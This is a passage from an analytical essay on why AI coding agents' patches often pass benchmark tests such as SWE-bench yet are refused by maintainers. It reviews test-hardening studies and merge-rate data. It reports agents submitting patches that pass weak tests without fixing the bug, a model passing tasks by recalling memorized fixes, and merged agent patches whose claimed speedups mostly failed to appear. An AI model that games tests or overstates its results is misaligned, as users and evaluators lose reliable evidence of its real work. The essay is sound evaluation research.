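Overly strict tests can't explain why maintainers refuse patches that pass, though. METR counts failing patches as refused, so a test that rejects sound work lowers both the test score and the merge score. Tests that are too lenient do help explain the gap, and OpenAI found those in SWE-Bench Pro as well, but they support the complaint that scores overstate usefulness. OpenAI's criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust the test score as a measure of ability, but it gives little reason to think that the maintainers were wrong.

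The case against the maintainers starts with their refusal of about a third of the golden patches. Other studies suggest how reviewers might misjudge AI code in particular. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined PRs that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-quality AI output. Maintainers closed most of these PRs without comment or review. Some refused AI code on principle, and some gave no reason except that the PR looked AI-generated. They may have been right about many of the PRs, but the closures don't show whether the code was bad. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* points out that agents often leave out the reasons for their design, and that a reviewer who can't follow the logic may refuse a sound solution.

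Maintainers also accept code they perhaps shouldn't. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written PRs. Many of the merged PRs introduced new linter warnings, and some introduced security scanner warnings without any visible discussion of security. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents claimed would make a program faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement under the study's main test conditions.

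Adjusting for the golden baseline removes only about a third of METR's gap. Even if every refusal of a golden patch was a mistake, mistakes at that rate would leave most of the gap unexplained. For mistakes to explain the rest, maintainers would have to misjudge AI patches more often than human ones. That could happen if they guessed which patches came from an AI. Code with no explanation may also be harder to trust, whoever wrote it.

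If this reading is right, a second maintainer from the same project would reverse many of the rejections, and more often for AI patches than for human ones. Acceptance should also rise if someone added a clear explanation to a patch, or removed the stylistic signs that an AI wrote it, without changing what the code does.

### Authors who combine the readings

METR makes arguments for all three readings, which are compatible because a patch can be useless as submitted and easy to repair with one comment, while the decision to accept or reject it is unreliable. Becker combines two of the readings in one talk. He treats passing tests and being mergeable as separate standards, but also notes that METR puts a lot of effort and computing into getting the best from models, which the coding tool Cursor may not have done for the developers in METR's productivity trial.

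OpenAI objects to tests that reject working code, yet one of its remedies is close to Cognition's. It points to GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks in which experts write the problems and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter sees the 2025 study as a reason to rely less on extrapolating METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), but still calls that extrapolation the best single piece of evidence available.

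### The questions that divide them

How to read the gap depends largely on whether the refused patches are broken or only untidy. If most are broken, the tests don't even measure whether code works, and a style guide won't help much. If most are untidy, better instructions might be enough. The code in the C++ warning falls between the two, since it works now but could break after someone else makes a reasonable change.

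How often two maintainers would agree also matters, because it affects whether an automatic grader could take over from them. METR collected only one decision on each patch, so its data can't show how often they agree. If maintainers object consistently, they can write their objections down as a rubric for a program to apply, which Cognition says it has done. If they don't, the rubric records one person's taste, and the program may add errors of its own. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu had a language model regrade patches from Snorkel's benchmark, and the model's verdict on whether a patch was "tasteful" differed from the official one 23% of the time.

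Finally, the gap may or may not close as models improve. In METR's 2026 data, maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR thinks much depends on whether language models can judge documentation and code quality well enough to serve as a training signal. If they can, companies could train for the qualities that tests miss, and the gap would be less likely to last. Given Cognition's and Snorkel's 2026 results, the LessWrong prediction that the gap would vanish in about a year looks too optimistic. But both companies used automatic graders, so their results don't show how many of the newer patches a maintainer would accept.

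## Where the tests err: broken patches passed and sound patches failed

If a refused patch is broken, a good enough test would have failed it before a maintainer saw it. Researchers who tested patches more thoroughly than SWE-bench Verified does estimate that about 8% to 20% of the patches that pass the benchmark are broken. The estimates vary with how thorough the testing is and what counts as broken. Tests also fail sound patches, and OpenAI found this to be common on the tasks that agents most often fail.

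### Tests that the grader leaves out

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) reported in *SWE-Bench+* that some solutions in the original SWE-bench had leaked, so a model could reproduce a fix instead of working it out, and that some tests were too weak to reject wrong patches. They built a new set of tasks from issues written after the models' training data ended, which removed the leaks, but weak tests remained a problem.

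That work covered one agent and the unscreened benchmark. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied SWE-bench Verified and three agents that had produced 877 passing patches between them. They noticed that the grader runs only the test files that the original PR changed, so a patch can break something that another test file covers and still pass.

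Wang and colleagues ran every test file in the repository on each patch. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one test that the golden patch passed. One of these patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an older format. The new encoder didn't match Django's existing decoder, so a decoder test failed. Since the projects had already written these tests, a benchmark could catch such patches with some extra computing time.

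### Comparing a patch with the golden patch

A project's own tests can't catch a mistake that nobody thought to test for. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a program that searches for cases where an agent's patch and the golden patch behave differently. PatchDiff first finds functions that the patches affect and the project's tests call directly. It then shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch and discards those that give unreliable results.

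One of the patches it exposed was for SymPy, the algebra library. SymPy can represent a point on a plane, and it refuses coordinates that are imaginary numbers. A user reported that creating the ordinary point (1, 2) crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". This happened only with evaluation turned off, a mode in which SymPy leaves expressions as they are instead of working them out. The crash came from this check:

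`if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):`

Here `im(a)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. For the coordinate 1 it should be 0, which Python treats as false, so SymPy accepts the point. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(a)` as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects a valid point.

The golden patch replaces `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, so SymPy raises an error only if it can determine that the imaginary part isn't zero. An agent called CodeStory put the whole check under the condition `if evaluate:`, so it doesn't run when evaluation is off. The reported crash disappears and the benchmark's tests pass. PatchDiff's test gives a point an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. SymPy correctly raises the error with the golden patch, but creates the invalid point with CodeStory's.

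PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches had also failed the project's full set of tests.

In one undecided case from Matplotlib, a charting library, saving a figure to a file crashed because one part of it, the canvas, can't be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out when saving and sets it to nothing when loading, a common approach. With the golden patch, the canvas is still available after loading. The issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

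If the inspected patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the project's full tests although PatchDiff found no difference, which brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. Wang and colleagues estimate that these patches inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about what the right behaviour is, which more testing wouldn't settle.

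### Writing harder tests

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, tried to improve the benchmark's tests directly by having GPT-4o write extra ones based on each issue and the project's existing tests. When a patch and the golden patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them were wrong.

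One task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, another chart library, handle missing data in pairs of x and y values. The original test removed values from both x and y. When the new test removed a value from x alone, the agent's patch raised an error. Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found that the grader sometimes parsed its logs incorrectly, for example when a test result ran over two lines. Fixing this brought the number of wrongly passed patches to 169.

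Two members of that team later helped build a more aggressive system, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It gives GPT-5 the issue, the golden patch and the original tests, and has it write further tests for unusual cases. It then identifies which lines of code the golden patch could affect and has the model write tests for any that no test has run yet.

A test can run a line without checking that it does the right thing, so SWE-ABS also checks its new tests against faulty patches. A language model deliberately writes faulty versions of the golden patch that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently. The system adds a test whenever a faulty version passes the new ones, and loosens any test that rejects a version that works correctly.

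The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents. They rejected at least one of these patches in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place, while another agent rose from eighth to second.

Many of the rejected patches are clearly wrong. For example, Django's admin pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. An issue asked Django to show the button to users who have permission to add records, because copying a record creates a new one. One agent's patch showed it only to users who also had permission to change records. No original test covered a user who can add records but not change them, so the patch passed even though it hides the button from those users. Yu, Cao and colleagues classified 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35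 to fixes that handled only some of the cases.

The number of broken patches that researchers find depends heavily on how thoroughly they test. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where agents scored much lower at the time, and the new tests rejected at least one passing patch for 97 of the tasks.

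### Security bugs and the maintainers' own tests

A security bug often comes with an input that crashes the program, and many benchmarks count the bug as fixed once that input no longer causes a crash. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much this check misses. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They ran each LLM-written patch against the crashing input, the project's existing tests, and the new tests that the developers had added with their own fix.

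| Model | Patches that stopped the crash | Patches that passed the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing tests hardly helped, since at least 94% of each model's patches passed them. For example, the `range()` function in the programming language PHP lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because PHP mistook the empty list for text. A patch could stop the crash by raising an error unless both endpoints are text. But PHP deliberately accepts mixtures such as `range(9.9, '0')` and converts the text to a number, so the patch would break that feature. It would still pass every existing test, but it fails the developers' new test, which checks the exact result of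 `range(9.9, '0')`.

The 32.7% estimates how many broken patches would pass a grader that lacked the tests developers add with a fix. SWE-bench runs those tests, so the figure isn't an estimate for SWE-bench. Some security benchmarks, including SEC-bench, lack them. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, and warns that a patch may merely suppress the crash or break normal use of the program.

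When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, it stopped the crash in 23 of the 25 C and C++ bugs, up from 18. The number of patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 7 to 9. In this small sample from an older model, the instructions did more to stop crashes than to produce the behaviour the developers wanted.

### Why stronger tests can be too strict

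A generated test usually takes its expected result from the golden patch. This is reasonable when the issue allows only one answer, but often many different behaviours would satisfy the issue, and the golden patch implements just one. Each added test based on the golden patch can rule out some of the other valid behaviours. With enough such tests, only patches that copy the golden patch's behaviour would pass.

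Yu, Cao and colleagues describe a case from the testing tool pytest. Pytest can print the values it passes to a test, and under a strict Python setting it crashed when a value was raw bytes instead of text. The golden patch converts the value to text safely and shortens the result to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a length, and the conversion function normally allows 240. One of the generated tests required the output to be at most 42 characters, so a correct patch that kept the normal length would fail.

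SWE-ABS has a step meant to remove such tests, but the researchers still found them in 53 of the 500 tasks when they checked by hand. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.78%. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15% of the passing patches.

The corrected tests are still imperfect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used the SWE-ABS results to assess AI reviewers and rechecked 90 of the Django patches with the help of language models. They judged that 8 of the 60 patches SWE-ABS had rejected were correct and that 3 of the 30 it had accepted were wrong. For 7 of the 8 wrongly rejected patches, the failing test had checked a detail that the issue left open, such as the wording of a message. For the other, the test itself was broken.

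That left 55 patches they considered wrong. For 32 of these, a language model judged that the issue might not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. If all of SWE-ABS resembled this small Django sample, about 7% of passing patches, not 20%, would clearly violate the issue.

But the issue description is also an incomplete standard for judging a patch. The SymPy user never asked for imaginary coordinates to remain forbidden, yet a maintainer would surely object to a patch that allowed them. Some of the 32 patches may have broken expectations like this, which nobody writes down because every contributor is supposed to share them. So 7% is probably too low an estimate of broken patches, just as 20% may be too high.

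### Sound patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that looked for tests that reject sound patches. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these tasks, about 82, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, though all of them had passed the 2024 screening.

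In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as with pylint's `get_annotation` function. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy PR fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

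A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the task description. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An agent without this knowledge could solve the stated problem and still fail the test.

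The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. The audit also couldn't reveal much about tests that are too lenient. These are easy to pass, so o3 would usually have solved those tasks, and they would rarely have been among the 138 audited.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro covered both kinds of error. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and confirmed 200 as broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

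These percentages are far below the share of Pro tasks in which SWE-ABS found weak tests, but the two methods use different criteria. SWE-ABS counts a task if its tests pass even one patch that the stronger tests reject. OpenAI counted a task only if the filter had flagged it and reviewers thought lenient tests were its main fault.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most 70%, so the best model must pass at least a third of them. Some broken tasks have lenient tests, and on others the model may guess or have memorized what the tests require.

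Sometimes a sound patch fails because of how the grader adds the developers' tests. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework written in Go, and added its own tests to the same file where the developers had put theirs. Because the agent had changed the surrounding text, the grader couldn't insert the developers' tests and recorded the patch as a failure. Such collisions affected about 32% of cases in one full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

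### Why METR found so few

METR checked patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue in 27 (3.7%), which seems to contradict OpenAI's audits.

Much of the difference could come from how the two organisations chose their tasks. If the 82 faulty tasks were the only ones in SWE-bench Verified and every agent failed them, faulty tests would explain 59% of the failures of a strong agent that failed 138 of the 500 tasks. They would explain only 27% for a weaker agent that failed 300, because it would also fail many fair tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with. METR pooled its results across models that included the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had only 30 passing patches on the 95 issues, and many of that model's failures probably came from bad patches rather than faulty tests.

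The mix of projects may also matter. METR's issues came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, while the examples in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified come from pylint, SymPy and Django.

Task selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because 27% of METR's 27 issues would still be about seven, not one. OpenAI and METR also checked different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers judged the patches agents had written. OpenAI's audit therefore counts a task with faulty tests even if no agent has ever submitted a good patch for it. In METR's study, a patch that failed an unfair test could also be wrong or too untidy for the maintainers to merge.

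METR's sample is also small, so one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%. The rate affects the size of METR's gap because METR counts every patch that fails the tests as one that maintainers would refuse. The agents failed about 42% of the time. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of those failures, the adjusted gap of 24.2 points would shrink by about two points. If they would have accepted 19%, it would shrink by about 12 points, or half. In both cases, the number of passing patches that maintainers refused would stay the same.

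### How many refusals better tests could prevent

METR's maintainers refused about 60 of every 100 passing patches. By Wang and colleagues' estimate, 11 of the 100 would be broken. SWE-ABS gives a higher figure for the models METR studied. When these models ran with the same simple set of tools, its stronger tests rejected about 23% of the passing patches by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 25% of those by GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. On these estimates, better tests could have caught between 11 and 25 of the 60 refused patches, or roughly a fifth to two-fifths.

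The higher figure matches the Hacker News reader's rough estimate from METR's chart, but it is probably somewhat too high because some of the SWE-ABS tests are too strict. Both figures are also based on the assumption that maintainers refuse every broken patch. METR's maintainers had to judge patches by reading the code, so they may well have accepted some broken ones, in which case better tests would prevent fewer refusals.

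Better tests would fail more of the broken patches, which would bring the test score down towards the merge score without making any more patches mergeable. If better tests failed 11 of every 100 patches that now pass, maintainers would accept about 40 of the remaining 89, or 45%. If they failed 25, maintainers would accept about 40 of the remaining 75, or 53%. The same maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches, so they would still reject working AI patches more often than human ones.

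The results for individual projects also suggest that weak tests aren't the main cause of the gap. SWE-ABS covered all 95 issues that METR used. Its stronger tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 35 of the 44 Sphinx issues, but in only 9 of the 19 for pytest and 9 of the 32 for scikit-learn. If weak tests were the main cause, METR's gap should be largest for Sphinx, but it was largest for pytest, at 43.1 points against 23.3 for Sphinx. This is only a hint, because the comparison rests on three projects and four reviewers, and the number of issues with weak tests doesn't show how many bad patches passed in each.

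Tests can enforce some of a project's conventions as well as its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found developer tests that check for trailing spaces, and excluded these tests because they wanted to count only patches that malfunction. It is much harder to write a test for whether a patch duplicates code already in the library, or whether the next contributor will understand the patch.

A test also cannot determine what the program should do when the issue does not say. In the Matplotlib case, someone has to decide whether a figure should still have its canvas after loading before anyone can write a fair test. A test copied from the golden patch would accept only one answer, and the agent would not be told that there had been a choice.

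## How far a maintainer's verdict can serve as the standard

The main argument for using the maintainer's verdict as the standard is that, on most projects, the maintainer decides what the tests don't cover. But the maintainers in METR's 2026 study rejected 32% of the golden patches, which their own projects had merged. Verdicts this noisy can still give a useful average over many patches, as long as researchers roughly understand the errors, but they are weak evidence about any single patch. They also suit some kinds of software better than others.

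### What the 68% baseline can correct

METR divides each model's merge score by the 68% golden baseline, which makes sense under a simple model of review. Let q be the share of an agent's patches that are acceptable, meaning that they deserve to be merged. Suppose reviewers accept an acceptable patch with probability r and never accept any other. The share they accept, m, is then:

m = q × r, so q = m / r

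The golden patches can be used to estimate r. If all of them are acceptable, q is 1 for that group and r equals the observed rate of 68%. An observed rate of 34% in another group then implies that 50% of that group's patches were acceptable, because 0.34 / 0.68 = 0.5.

With only 47 golden patches, r is uncertain. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or about 6.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. An observed 34% could therefore mean that anywhere from 42% to 62% of the patches were acceptable. On METR's averages, the raw merge score of about 23% would rise to between 28% and 42%, still 16 to 30 points below the test score of 58%. Closing the gap completely would require an r of about 40%, meaning that maintainers refuse six in ten patches they ought to accept, and chance in the choice of golden patches can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

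A bigger worry is the model's assumption that reviewers never accept patches they should refuse, since they surely accept some. Suppose they accept unacceptable patches at rate f and acceptable ones at rate r. If a share q of all patches is acceptable, the observed acceptance rate is m = qr + (1 − q)f, which gives q = (m − f) / (r − f). With f at 10%, an observed 34% means that only 41% of the patches were acceptable. METR has little evidence about f. Among the few test-failing patches it sent for review, the maintainers accepted work on only one issue in 27, which suggests that they rarely accept plainly broken code. METR could have checked f better by mixing in working PRs that the projects had once refused, but it didn't.

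Some golden patches may also fall short of today's standards. If a tenth of them did, the maintainers would have accepted about 76% of the acceptable ones, and the estimate would drop from 50% to 45%.

If the maintainers recognised some of the golden patches, the estimate would move the other way. Suppose they recognised a quarter of them and accepted all of those. To reach 68% overall, they must have accepted only about 57% of the rest. The right value of r for unfamiliar work would then be 57%, and an observed 34% would mean that about 60% of the patches were acceptable.

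The model also assumes that every acceptable patch has the same chance of being accepted. In METR's data, maintainers rated the average golden patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, and METR concludes that their subjective judgment matters most when a patch is nearly mergeable. If reviewers nearly always accept clean patches and disagree only about borderline ones, then r depends on the share of acceptable patches that are borderline. That share is probably higher for agents' patches than for finished human work. Dividing by 68% would then correct too little, although the same reviewers would also accept some patches that fall just short of acceptable. METR has only one decision per patch, so its data can't separate these effects.

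Finally, the golden patches had already been through review. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, studied two projects that review every change. In one, the code-quality monitoring tool ConQAT, at least half of a random sample of tasks had two or more changes during review. This history helps METR estimate r, which requires patches that clearly deserve merging. It is a problem only if someone reads the adjusted score as a comparison with people, whose first attempts would presumably also score below 68%.

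### Whether objections to quality reflect real costs

Maintainers could agree perfectly and still set a poor standard if they objected to harmless things. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009), a study from before AI agents, analysed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 by students. The programmers had already tested the code, at least briefly. Of the 759 defects that reviewers reported, about 75% had no effect on what the program visibly did. Mäntylä and Lassenius call these evolvability defects, which make code less compliant with standards, more error-prone, or harder to understand, change or extend.

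Beller and colleagues found nearly the same ratio in open-source projects. They classified over 1,400 changes that programmers made to code under review, and 69% to 81% of the changes in their three samples concerned maintainability. Reviewers have long spent most of their effort on the quality of working code, whoever wrote it, so METR's maintainers could have rejected working patches without being hostile to AI.

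In the company's reviews, 55% of the evolvability defects concerned structure, roughly a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and about a tenth concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. One kind of structural defect was code written by hand when a ready-made function existed. METR's staff made the same complaint about the agent's string-slicing function in the 2025 study.

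Poor structure does seem to slow down later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius summarise two older experiments, each comparing two systems that had the same functions but different structures. In one, adding features to the poorly structured system took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. In the other, changing requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites earlier findings that components with more reviewed changes tended to need fewer fixes after release, though careful teams may both review more and make fewer mistakes.

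The evidence on layout is more mixed. In one study that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, readers understood code better with indents of two or four spaces than with none or six. This supports a reviewer who objects to missing indentation, but one who insists on four spaces over two is probably defending a convention.

These results concern types of defect, and an individual objection can be wrong or trivial. In ordinary review, the programmer can dispute it. Beller and colleagues found that author and reviewer together dropped 7% to 9% of review comments in ConQAT and 35% in GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules. METR's agents couldn't answer their reviewers, so every objection stood. Reviewers would probably have withdrawn some of their refusals if the agents had been able to reply.

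Reviewers in a settled team may share a standard. In ConQAT, knowing who reviewed a task didn't significantly improve predictions of how many changes it would need. Some of the developers had worked together for more than eight years, and one credited the review process with giving them a common understanding of how to write code. This is encouraging for using maintainers as judges, but the predictions were about the number of changes, not whether the code would be merged.

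How much an evolvability defect matters depends on what happens to the code afterward. Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that it makes very little sense to look for such defects in software that nobody will modify. A scikit-learn maintainer's verdict is a reasonable standard for a library that people will extend for years, but a poor one for a script that someone will run once.

### When agents have to extend their own code

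The experiments on structure timed human programmers, but future maintainers may increasingly be agents. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents build on their own earlier work. It has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the design.

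In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version would still pass that version's tests, but it has to rewrite much of the code later.

Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

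mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a program might have one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 3 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120 and the small ones have 3 × √25 = 15 each, so erosion is 120 / 180, or 67%.

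That is close to the average of 68% for the 15 agents they tested, compared with 34% for 473 human-run Python repositories. Verbosity averaged 44% for agents and 19% for the repositories. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, but it also rose in 53% of the repositories. The agents' code declined several times faster per step, though this comparison is rough because a checkpoint and a sampled commit from a repository's history are different amounts of work. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options.

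It's less clear that the decline hurt the agents. They passed the tests of explicitly required behaviour at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start but only 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Messy code could have caused this, but so could harder requirements and a longer program to read.

An experiment with prompts comes closer to testing whether messy code causes later failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%. If cleaner code made later steps easier, the agent should have passed more checkpoints, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instruction may have distracted the agent from the task, and three to eight checkpoints may be too few for good design to help. The benchmark supports maintainers' suspicion that agents leave code in a worse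 state than people do, but it doesn't yet show that this makes the next agent's work fail.

Better instructions alone may not close METR's gap. In the prompt experiment, they improved the code from the start, but in most cases it still got worse with each extension.

### Acceptance in ordinary projects

If METR's maintainers were unusually strict, agents should do better on real projects, and at first sight they appear to. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* and *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* count PRs that five coding agents wrote for GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares agent PRs with human ones, excluding those still open. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent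 at Meta that proposes a fix when a test starts failing.

| Patches | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent PRs on GitHub | 33,596 | 71.5% |
| Python refactoring PRs by the same agents | 438 | 73.5% |
| Agent PRs, closed or merged | 31,268 | 76.8% |
| Human PRs, closed or merged | 6,135 | 82.8% |
| Fixes by Meta's agent that passed its automatic checks | 1,589 | 25.5% |
| Test-passing AI patches in METR's study | 265 | about 40% |
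| Golden patches in METR's study | 47 | 68% |

The GitHub rates depend on more than the quality of the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 PRs and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant factor in whether a PR was merged, for both agent and human PRs. Many PRs are also merged without an independent review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in an average project, someone other than the author reviewed only about 25% of merged agent PRs, compared with 48% of merged human ones. Among agent PRs that got any review, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.6% were reviewed only by AI, though maintainers may read a PR without leaving a comment.

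The pooled rates also depend on which agent people used. OpenAI's Codex wrote 321 of the 438 refactoring PRs, and projects merged 81.6% of those, compared with 51% of the other agents' PRs. In the larger collection, half of the decided Codex PRs were decided within an hour. Perhaps the person running Codex often checked the result first and opened a PR only if it looked good. METR's maintainers got every passing patch, including those that a sensible user would have thrown away.

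This kind of filtering seems to be common. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which 61% of contributors said they review AI-assisted code line by line and test it thoroughly before submitting it, and only 5% said they do little or no review. Contributors may overstate how carefully they review, but even partial filtering would raise the merge rate.

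Agents may also work more often in projects that merge most of the PRs they receive. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers the files that developers use to set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of PRs by agents whose involvement was undisclosed, 76.3% of PRs by disclosed agents, and 78.9% of human PRs. Within the same repository, however, the merge rate was 4 points lower for undisclosed agents than for people, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents. Undisclosed agents had a higher overall rate because of the projects they worked in. The larger deficit for disclosed agents might reflect prejudice against PRs known to involve AI, but the two groups of PRs may also differ in other ways.

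*Merged, Not Measured* has the comparison closest to METR's, because the same maintainers reviewed both agent and human PRs. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent PRs and 53% of the human ones. Projects then merged the approved PRs at nearly the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Most of the remaining gap in merges came from people merging their own work. Among PRs without outside approval, 61% of the human ones were merged, usually by their authors, but only 12% of the agent ones.

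On these figures, outside reviewers approved agents' work about two-thirds as often as people's. In METR's study, the equivalent ratio was nearly 0.6 among patches that had passed the tests. The similarity is suggestive, but approval rates differed widely between projects. In crewAI, a toolkit for building agents, outside reviewers approved 31 of 283 agent PRs and 205 of 284 human ones. In Airbyte, which moves data between systems, they approved 72 of 169 agent PRs and only 17 of 162 human ones. Airbyte still merged 152 of those 162 human PRs, so a missing approval there mostly meant that nobody had asked for one.

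Most merged agent PRs show no sign of human help after submission. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent PRs and found rounds of feedback in 7.7% and code added by a reviewer in another 7.7%. Even if projects would have refused all of those PRs without the help, a merge rate of 71.5% would fall only to about 60%. The help went mainly to PRs from Copilot and Devin. It was visible in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged PRs and 25 of Devin's 107, but in only one of Codex's 167. These counts don't include edits that people made before submitting.

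Meta's result is well below METR's, even though each fix had made the failing test pass and had also passed the company's wider automatic checks and an AI judge of quality. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of the 1,589 fixes and accepted 405, or 25.5% of the total. Nobody had asked for these fixes, and many came too late or weren't needed. In a sample of 100 comments, 47 concerned tests that someone had already repaired or that failed only intermittently. Some engineers said they didn't know the code well enough to review the change. Others used a partly correct fix as the starting point for their own. The acceptance rate therefore depends on both the quality of the code and whether anyone still needed it. The agent also ran on Meta's Llama models in early 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents would achieve.

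A merge rate measures how often projects accepted patches under their usual conditions, where the person deciding may be the person who requested the patch. METR asked whether an informed outsider would accept a patch on its merits. The high merge rates on GitHub therefore don't refute METR's result, which also doesn't predict what share of agents' PRs a project will merge.

### How workload and policy affect verdicts

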